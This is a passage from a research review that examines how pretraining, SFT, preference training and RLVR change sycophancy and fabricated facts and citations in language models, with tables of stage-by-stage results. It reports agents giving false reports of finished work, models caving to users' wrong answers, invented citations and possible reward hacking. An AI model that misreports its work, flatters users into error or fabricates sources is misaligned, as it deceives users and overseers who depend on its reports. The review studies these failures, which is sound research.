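| Model | Base score | Separate mid-training | SFT | Preference training | Last stage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4 | +24.7 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 71.6 | – | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1 | – | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | 93.5 |

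The last stage is RLVR for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. For SmolLM3, it is a merge with another checkpoint.

The three models end within two points of one another, but their increases came at different stages. SmolLM3's increase came entirely from a mid-training stage on worked reasoning, and SFT slightly reduced it. SFT accounted for 59% of Tülu 3's increase and DPO for another third. In Olmo 3, SFT added 8.0 of the 21.9 points (37%) and RLVR added 11.7 (53%). Most of Olmo 3's increase therefore came after SFT, which contradicts the general conclusion that SFT and pretraining establish the behaviour. The narrower claim that preference training isn't the main cause still holds for this model, because DPO added only 2.2 points.

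Olmo 3's RLVR stage increased agreement with users' opinions, which is surprising because RLVR is known for rewarding correct answers. The largest rise was on political questions, from 75.2% to 93.0%. The stage also included general chat, and the way those replies were scored may have favoured agreement. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Repeating the stage without the chat tasks would be one way to do so.

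On ELEPHANT, measuring the rise supports the original conclusion. Olmo 3 gained 31.0 of its 33.9 points during SFT, and the other two models reached or exceeded their final scores by the end of that stage. On SycEval, there was no overall rise to measure, because every model's final score was lower than its base score. The paper also averages the ratio of SFT to preference-tuned scores across all nine comparisons and gets 101%. Cases in which preference training reduced sycophancy have ratios above 100%, so they offset the cases in which it increased sycophancy.

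### What the training data seem to contain

To find out why SFT might teach agreement, Yang and colleagues scored the training data. They first compared a model's internal activity when it agreed and when it disagreed in answering opinion questions. The average difference is a direction in the model's internal space. They then ran samples from each dataset through the model and measured how far the activity lay along that direction.

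SFT and preference data had similar average scores. They were equal for SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher for Olmo 3. But the models were trained on many more SFT examples than preference pairs: 43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 times for Olmo 3 and 7 times for Tülu 3. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that most of the sycophantic text that models are trained on probably comes from SFT.

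The contents of those datasets make this doubtful. Olmo 3's four highest-scoring datasets are two collections of mathematics problems, one of Python exercises and a mixture of older language tasks. A typical example from the top set is about how much weight a farmer named Mr. Johnson's cows have gained. Conversations with real users, where one would expect flattery, score only about a quarter as high. SmolLM3's top set consists of summaries. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring text tends to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". The score may therefore reflect tone and style more than agreement.

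The researchers' own checks point to further problems. If the direction represents sycophancy, adding it to a model's activity should make its replies more sycophantic. Adding it raised judged sycophancy, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in Olmo 3. Subtracting it did lower Olmo 3's score, to 16.2. When they used the base model to score Tülu 3's datasets, the ranking changed almost completely (rank correlation 0.18), so the list of its worst datasets isn't reliable.

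Counting examples also treats the two kinds of training as if they worked the same way. Preference training uses pairs of responses, so the relevant measure is how much higher the preferred response scores than the rejected one. The preferred response scored higher on average in all three families, by 0.025 for SmolLM3, 0.020 for Olmo 3 and 0.021 for Tülu 3. Yet preference training lowered the SycEval score of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised that of Olmo 3. Data with nearly the same score difference had opposite effects, so the difference is a poor guide to what a stage will do. The researchers also could not score the RLVR data, which consist of prompts without responses, so the analysis omits the stage that most increased Olmo 3's agreement with opinions.

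### The same models under different tests

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They started with 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways that named no alternative, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." In six more challenges, the user named a specific wrong option. They didn't test base models.

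The table shows the results for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at each training stage. All figures are percentages, and higher means more agreement.

| Model and test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3** | | | | |
| No alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Wrong option named (Blank and colleagues) | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| SycEval, wrong answer named (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
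| Opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| **Tülu 3** | | | | |
| No alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | – | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| No alternative named (Yao and colleagues) | 20 or less in each fifth | Highest | Below SFT | Below SFT |
| Wrong option named (Blank and colleagues) | – | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| SycEval, wrong answer named (Yang and colleagues) | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
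| Opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (Yang and colleagues) | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Two studies disagree about the effect of DPO on Olmo 3. Yang and colleagues found that it added only 3.3 points on SycEval, whereas Blank and colleagues found that it raised the rate at which the model gave up its answer from about 12% to 32%. Both groups tested the same checkpoints, so the difference must come from the tests. The most likely reason is that SycEval always names a wrong answer, while Blank and colleagues' test offered no alternative. When they also named a wrong answer, with the same questions and answer format, the SFT checkpoint already gave up its answer 97.5% of the time. That left DPO almost no room to raise the rate, which fell slightly.

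The wording of a challenge matters even when it names no alternative. Across the 11 wordings, the SFT checkpoint's rate ranged from 0% to 65%, and the DPO checkpoint's from 0% to 92%. A study that used only one wording could have reported almost any effect of DPO from zero to nearly 50 points. The average effect of 19 points is more informative, but it still depends on which 11 wordings the researchers chose.

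SycEval also differs in subject matter. DPO raised Olmo 3's rate from 46.9% to 53.5% in mathematics and lowered it from 86.7% to 82.2% in medicine, so the overall change of 3.3 points combines two larger changes in opposite directions. The models wrote full answers to SycEval's questions, whereas Blank and colleagues required a single letter, which gives a model no chance to reconsider the problem. Nobody has varied these factors separately.

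Differences between the tests also explain most of the disagreement about base models. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, base models rarely changed their answer after a bare objection. On SycEval they gave in to the user in 59% to 78% of attempts, more often than the tuned models. SycEval names a wrong answer and supports it with invented arguments and citations. Half the time it does this before the model has answered, so the model has no earlier answer to repeat. When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative, Llama 3.1's base model switched on about half of the questions. That is close to its 59% on SycEval, so the two studies don't really conflict for this model.

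The prompt format probably also made base models look more pliable. Because these models had no chat template, Yang and colleagues gave them a plain transcript of the question, the answer and the user's rebuttal, followed by the label "Revised Answer:". People seldom write that label above an answer they haven't changed, so a model trained to predict text should tend to predict a different answer. The tuned models received the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message, without the label. The apparent fall in capitulation from the base model to SFT may therefore be partly due to the difference in prompts. Repeating the test with "Answer:" in place of "Revised Answer:" would show how much of the fall is due to the label.

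For Tülu 3, the groups agree on the direction of the effect. DPO made the model less likely to give up a correct answer, whether or not the user suggested a different one. It also increased the model's agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 points, so a developer who measured only one of these behaviours would misjudge the effect on the other. DPO reduced capitulation in Tülu 3 but increased it in Olmo 3, a difference that Blank and colleagues attribute mainly to the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses.

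## Fabricated facts and citations at each training stage

Invented citations are a convenient form of fabrication to study because a source either exists or doesn't. Naboulsi counted them in Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and in OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each of these three lineages includes a base model, an SFT checkpoint, a DPO checkpoint and a final release. Naboulsi preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model.

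### Inability or incentive

The 900 questions divide equally among US federal case law, academic papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known sources, 100 are about real but obscure ones (cited between 2 and 49 times), and 100 are about things that don't exist. For the last group, Naboulsi searched four databases and rejected any candidate that resembled a real title.

The obscure and unanswerable questions are meant to test whether models fabricate sources only because they can't retrieve real ones, or also because training has rewarded them for looking well sourced. A model can't supply an obscure source it hasn't memorized, just as it can't supply one that doesn't exist. Naboulsi argues that inability alone should therefore produce similar behaviour on both kinds of question. A reward for looking well sourced should produce different behaviour, because only the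 obscure questions have a correct citation. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions.

But the two kinds of question might produce the same result even if incentives cause fabrication. This is because a grader who never checks sources would reward an invented citation equally in both cases, and a model that lacks information about a source can't easily distinguish whether it is obscure or nonexistent.

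Each model answered every question under four prompts. One contained only the question. The others added a request for at least two citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, or a request for a long answer with no mention of sources. This produced 43,200 responses. Naboulsi counted a response as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and as not fabricated if it cited nothing.

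On obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. These figures are approximate because they come from a statistical model that assumes every stage multiplies the odds by the same factor. An analysis without that assumption shows that most of the rise came with SFT. The odds of fabrication were 10 times the base model's after SFT and 17 times after DPO, and they were still 17 times after the final stage. For a base model that fabricates in 5% of its responses, those odds would mean a fabrication rate of about 35% after SFT, and about 47% after DPO and after the final stage.

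The study did not find the predicted larger increase in fabrication on obscure questions. Each stage raised the odds of fabrication on obscure questions by 1.09 times as much as on well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83%. The estimate then fell to 0.93, meaning the odds rose slightly less on obscure questions than on well-known ones. On unanswerable questions, the odds rose more slowly than on well-known ones, perhaps because fabrication was already more common on unanswerable questions.

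Inability alone poorly explains such a large rise, because post-training is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. But a model that had become more willing to cite could show a rise on all three kinds of question without any special incentive to invent.

### What happens when the user asks for sources

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping each model's weights fixed. These are the estimated shares of responses with an invented citation:

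| Models | Question only | Asked for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Tuned | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

Longer answers leave more room for citations, so Naboulsi used the long-answer prompt as a control. With that prompt, 45.5% of the tuned models' responses contained fabrications, compared with about 28 percentage points more when the prompt asked for citations. Length therefore explains only a small part of the increase.

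When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing anything, so the fall in their rate isn't evidence of honesty. The fall also depends on which base models are in the sample. With all 15 checkpoints, including the atypical Qwen2.5-72B base model, the base models' rate hardly changed (11.9% to 10.1%), while the tuned models' rate still rose from 35.2% to 74.9%.

Base models also seldom cite under the other prompts. The table gives the share of responses with at least one citation, over all four prompts:

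| Lineage | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

Citing, like fabrication, rises a lot at SFT, less at DPO and almost not at all afterwards. Much of what post-training adds may therefore be the habit of citing, while gaps in the model's knowledge make many of the citations false. A response with more citations is also more likely to contain a false one. If each citation has a 40% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a response with two citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

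Naboulsi adjusted the 15-checkpoint analysis for the number of citations, and the odds ratio for the difference between base and tuned models' reactions to the request fell from 6.8 to 2.3. The adjustment doesn't cleanly separate citing more from inventing more, because the request itself increases the number of citations.

Tuned models may also be following instructions. A model that has learned to do what users ask will supply two sources when asked for two, whether or not it knows any. The long-answer control can't rule this out. The prompt that favoured admitting uncertainty cut the share of responses with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%, which suggests that much of the behaviour depends on what the user seems to want.

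### Would a careless grader prefer the inventions?

To test whether a plausible reward could favour fabrication, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on Tülu 3 responses. The model's only inputs were the number of citations, their format, and the plausibility of the authors' names and the venues, so it had no information on whether a source existed. It scored OLMo 2 Instruct's response above the base model's in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs.

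When both responses had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The preference model therefore rewarded the number of sources, and how convincing they looked had little effect. This shows that an evaluator who counts sources without checking them would favour the tuned models, but it doesn't show that the rewards used to train Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 worked this way.

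Naboulsi asks whether fake citations are reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, and answers "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require training the same model with different rewards. Most of the rise came with SFT, which has no reward, so a reward could have caused that part only indirectly, through the assistants that wrote the example responses.

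The automatic judge's errors make the exact rates uncertain. The judge at first skipped citations that the databases had accepted. Naboulsi hand-checked 20 of these and found only 12 valid, so the judge re-examined 6,852 of them. Without this correction, the tuned models' rate when asked for citations was 57.2% instead of 73.7%, still far above the 31.7% when asked only the question. In a hand-labelled sample of 150 citations, the judge caught 78% of the fabrications.

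The judge also lacked access to the case-law database. A web search can confirm that a case exists without confirming its volume and page number, so the study may have missed some invented legal references. The judge never flagged a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support, so the study provides no evidence about that error.

### Fine-tuning on facts the base model doesn't know

SFT may also teach a model to fabricate, because it trains the model to imitate responses that often contain facts the base model never learned.

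Two studies from 2024 gave early support to this idea. According to *PRISM* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data increase hallucination as the model eventually learns them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes Kang and colleagues' finding that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response imitates those it saw for unfamiliar examples during training. If those responses confidently gave a date, the model would probably do the same.

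In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the first experiment, mainly on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They classed a fact as known if the model answered correctly under every version of the prompt, and unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other known facts. After one or two passes through the data, the model had learned the question format and got 93% of the test facts right. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at 96%.

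To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. If a general habit of answering had caused the drop, it should have been equal in both cases, because the model learned to answer both sets of questions. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names.

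However, they tested only facts the model had known before training. A habit of answering would do the most harm on questions the model had never known the answers to, where it should abstain. Interference and a habit of answering could therefore cause different errors in the same model. The damage was also smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, the model's accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%.

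The weakness underlying fabrication begins in pretraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models become overconfident in wrong predictions as soon as they start acquiring facts. When a model is later fine-tuned on facts about new individuals, its knowledge of earlier ones deteriorates faster than it learns the new facts.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on real instruction data by removing claims outside the base model's knowledge. A language model split each response into claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question twice. The researchers kept a claim if answers to at least two of the questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. A language model then rewrote the response without the other claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too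 little remained.

They then varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals (302 in 2,079 examples) the same. Afterwards, the models wrote biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in training data | Biography claims supported by evidence | Refusals | Total supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

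Raising the share of known claims in the training data from none to half made almost no difference. Results improved only when the researchers removed all the unknown claims, and the model then refused far more often. A likely reason is that refusals in that version's training data marked the limits of the base model's knowledge, whereas the training data in the other two versions also included confident answers beyond those limits. The supported share excludes refusals, so some of the gain comes from the model declining to write about the hardest people. Users would see fewer fabricated claims but also fewer true ones. The training responses in the three versions also contained different numbers of claims, which may have affected the results.

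### Later stages can reduce fabrication

Becker and colleagues also tested the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on the same biographies:

| Stage | Claims supported by evidence | Refusals | Total supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.7% | 9 | 4,638 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 200 | 5,230 |
| RLVR | 51.8% | 229 | 4,860 |

By these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 after SFT to 4,500 after RLVR. Refusals can't fully explain the drop, because the DPO model wrote far fewer biographies than the SFT model but produced more true claims. On a broader set of 500 people, places and other subjects, the share of claims that were supported hardly changed, from 77.9% after SFT to 78.5% after RLVR.

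By contrast, Naboulsi found that DPO increased fabricated citations, and Huang and colleagues found more confident errors after every stage of Tülu 3. The lineages and tasks all differ, so the comparison can't show which matters. But it does show that later training doesn't always increase fabrication, and that teaching a model to decline can outweigh other pressures to answer. Becker and colleagues didn't test the Olmo 3 base model, so their results don't show how much fabrication SFT added.

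### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Several studies nevertheless link reinforcement learning to hallucination. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models, each with an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more on three benchmarks. This is limited evidence about reinforcement learning because four of the six reasoning models learned to reason through SFT on text written by DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning of their own. One of the benchmarks also couldn't measure fabrication, since the model only chose which of two given answers was correct.

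Li and Ng also explain this mathematically. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly and earns a reward only when it does, it learns nothing from most attempts at a hard question. In their simplified analysis, the standard deviation of the training signal is √((1 − p)/p) times its average. This ratio is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%, so learning on hard questions is very erratic. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward and gets no signal to change.

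These arguments explain why accuracy rewards may fail to correct an error, but not why training would create more errors. Li and Ng's third argument is that models must keep their probabilities spread out to discover correct answers, which increases hallucination. The Tülu 3 results are evidence against this, since RLVR made that model's probabilities more concentrated.

They propose adding a reward of 1 for each reasoning sentence that the evidence supports and −1 for each one it contradicts, averaged over the response. They report that this reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. Changing the reward can therefore reduce fabrication, but this doesn't prove that the usual reward caused it.

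*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) identified a more direct way for reinforcement learning to teach false facts. An accuracy reward applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. In their example, a model correctly names Mount Everest but states in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. Training reinforces the false statement together with the correct answer. In their experiments, between 25% and 55% of reasoning sentences contained a false fact.

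Atmakuru and Goyal trained six models on factual questions and extracted false statements from responses that had earned a reward. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question with the statement as one of four options, then measured how often the model chose it before and after the reward. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false statements the models produced on questions outside the training set, it rose by only 0.17 points, so a general increase in confidence can't explain the difference.

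Retracting a false statement during reasoning gave no protection. Models memorized retracted and unretracted statements almost equally, with differences of at most 0.18 points. The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because the training method, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of rewards

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each correct attempt if seven are right. Training therefore reinforces a rare correct response, including any false statements in it, about seven times as strongly as a common one.

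After this training, models also became less willing to reject the false facts. When the researchers replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often than before the reward. A common penalty for moving too far from the starting model reduced memorization by only 0.52 points.

The multiple-choice test doesn't show how often a model would produce the false fact on its own in conversation. The other options were plausible distractors and may not have included the right answer, so a model that chose the false fact didn't necessarily rank it above the truth. But the researchers also measured the probability of each false statement given the original question, and it rose sharply after the reward and stayed higher. The average effect is small and compatible with Olmo 3 becoming more accurate overall during RLVR.

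### Invented actions and false reports of finished work

A user can check a software agent's report of its work only by reading the record of its actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared reports with records automatically. They asked 12 models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit, and checked whether text from every file had reached the model. A file counted if at least one line unique to it had reached the model.

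In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. Of these runs, 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. Only the false claims count as fabrication here. They could hide serious problems, since agents that made them missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

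Evidence from ordinary use suggests that the problem is still common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found a false or unsupported claim about the work in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent said its change would create any missing database tables. The agent had made the change, but the code discarded every command that would have created a table.

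Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on customer-service tasks. The share of failures in which the agent falsely reported success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. These models differ in far more than reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, agents falsely reported success in 45% and 48% of failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result, they did so in 3%.

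No study found so far compares false reports of finished work across base, SFT, preference and reinforcement-learning checkpoints. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward responses that look successful because they don't check the work, but they didn't test this. They cite OpenAI's account of o3, which attributes the model's false claims about its actions to such graders. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, by a false claim or by omission. Without results for the same models before that training, this figure can't show whether the training helped.

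The nearest comparison during training is a study of invented tool use, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which tested models on tasks where they had either no tool or only an irrelevant one. Tool hallucination rose as reinforcement learning progressed, even when the training data contained no tool use. This suggests that reinforcement learning on reasoning can also affect claims about actions, though inventing a tool isn't the same as reporting work the agent never did.

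*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares training stages, but it studies models that silently depart from the task they were given. In a controlled run, SFT increased this behaviour by 8.7 percentage points and DPO by another 11.5, while RLVR had mixed effects in the public checkpoints. For a similar test of completion reports, the checkpoints from every stage would have to be able to handle long agent tasks. A base model that can't use the tools would do no work that it could misreport, so the comparison might have to begin after SFT.

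## What preference data and reward models reward

Preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give up a correct answer, but made Olmo 3 more likely to. Its effect on agreement depends on what the reward favours and how the model behaved beforehand, and the mathematics shows how these combine.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

A reward model gives each response a number, r. Developers usually fit these numbers to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out together with the training objective. It assumes that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

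P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 3, A has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

The developers then train the assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. For each prompt, they try to maximize

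average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(tuned probability ÷ starting probability) over the tuned model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and increases as they diverge, and β sets the price of diverging. The solution is

tuned probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it. DPO has the same solution. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the tuned model itself represents the reward, which equals β × ln(tuned probability ÷ starting probability) plus a constant for each prompt. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows the direction in which it pushes.

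Suppose 30% of a model's responses to some prompt wrongly agree with the user, and agreement earns one extra unit of r/β. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training multiplies them by e, about 2.72, which gives 1.16, so the share of agreeing responses rises to about 54%. Other starting points and rewards give very different results:

| Extra r/β for agreeing | Start at 1% | Start at 10% | Start at 30% | Start at 60% |
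|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 4% | 14% | 36% |
| +1 | 3% | 23% | 54% | 80% |
| +2 | 7% | 45% | 76% | 92% |

The effects of the starting model and the reward add up in log-odds, but not in percentage points. The same reward makes a response 24 percentage points more likely if the starting model gives it 30% of the time, but less than 2 points more likely if the starting model gives it 1% of the time. A response that the starting model never gives stays at zero, whatever its reward.

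### When agreement rises

In this example, every agreeing response earns the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat the general case, in which some agreeing responses earn much more than others. If p is the share of the starting model's responses that agree, they prove that

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ is its average over the rest. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of response, so a moderately biased reward has little effect on a model that almost always corrects a mistake before preference training.

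When optimization is weak (a large β), the condition reduces to comparing average rewards, but under strong optimization a few very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose r/β is 1 for every correcting response, 4 for a tenth of the agreeing ones and 0 for the rest. Agreeing responses have a lower average (0.4), but m₁ is 6.4 and m₀ is 2.7, so agreement rises from 30% to 50%. If β is four times as large, every value of r/β shrinks to a quarter and agreement falls slightly, to 28%. A developer could therefore see no problem in a short, cautious run but a serious one after optimizing the same reward more strongly.

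Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the labels. The reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Agreeing responses get the higher average reward if the log-odds that raters prefer them, averaged over these pairs, are positive. This holds when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices. Otherwise, the raters' bias towards agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the errors of fit.

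The reward can favour correction on average even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing is outrageous. They choose agreement in 54% of all judgments, but the average log-odds of choosing it is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

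Raters can reward agreement with whoever is asking. A model trained on their ratings then learns to agree with users on either side of a debate, even if the data contain equal numbers from each side. Raters may also prefer responses that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias towards agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as when users of a product rate its responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

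They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a user's false belief. For a single prompt, the penalty is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the first example, it cancels the extra unit, and agreement stays at 30%. They prove that among all policies that don't increase agreement on the prompt, the resulting policy is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't lower the starting 30%, so it wouldn't reduce agreement learned in pretraining or SFT. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training against an imperfect one may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. They haven't trained a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several responses.

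They measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each question with a mistaken suggestion from the user, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they sampled several responses from a tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, the overall effect of training with these reward models depends on which prompts developers use.

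### Human preferences for agreement

The best-known evidence that human raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a regression to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

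They also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for detail, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while each endorsement was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, although for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

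Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Selecting the best of up to 32 responses with the Claude 2 reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers, but some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues inferred that pretraining and SFT probably contributed to it. These findings support a much weaker claim than the popular explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

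Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question with three datasets and a grader that also judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
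|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that deserved agreement. The same is true of Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when the moral claim was wrong. They were ordinary users of a public site judging responses to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues would expect the most bias in that setting. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence for that expectation.

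Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, but a weak preference in the labels can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, which gives log-odds of 0.35 when ties are left out. If that were the whole reward gap between agreeing and correcting, dividing it by a β of 0.1 would give 3.5, enough to raise agreement from 30% to about 94%. Real training wouldn't raise agreement nearly that much, and dividing by β magnifies the reward for truthfulness by the same factor. The size of the bias in the labels is therefore a poor predictor of its effect, which can only be measured by training a model.

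### Changing the reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a language model as the judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write a grading rubric for each. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. For each value, they trained two copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct, one with a rubric that emphasized the value and one with a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

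After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and their counterparts in 36.9%. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing, up from 1.7 points at step 500. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The rubrics clearly caused the difference, but it is small compared with the 37.9% rate under a neutral judge. Even with values selected to produce an effect, this much training changed the rate by only three points, so most of the agreement must have had another source.

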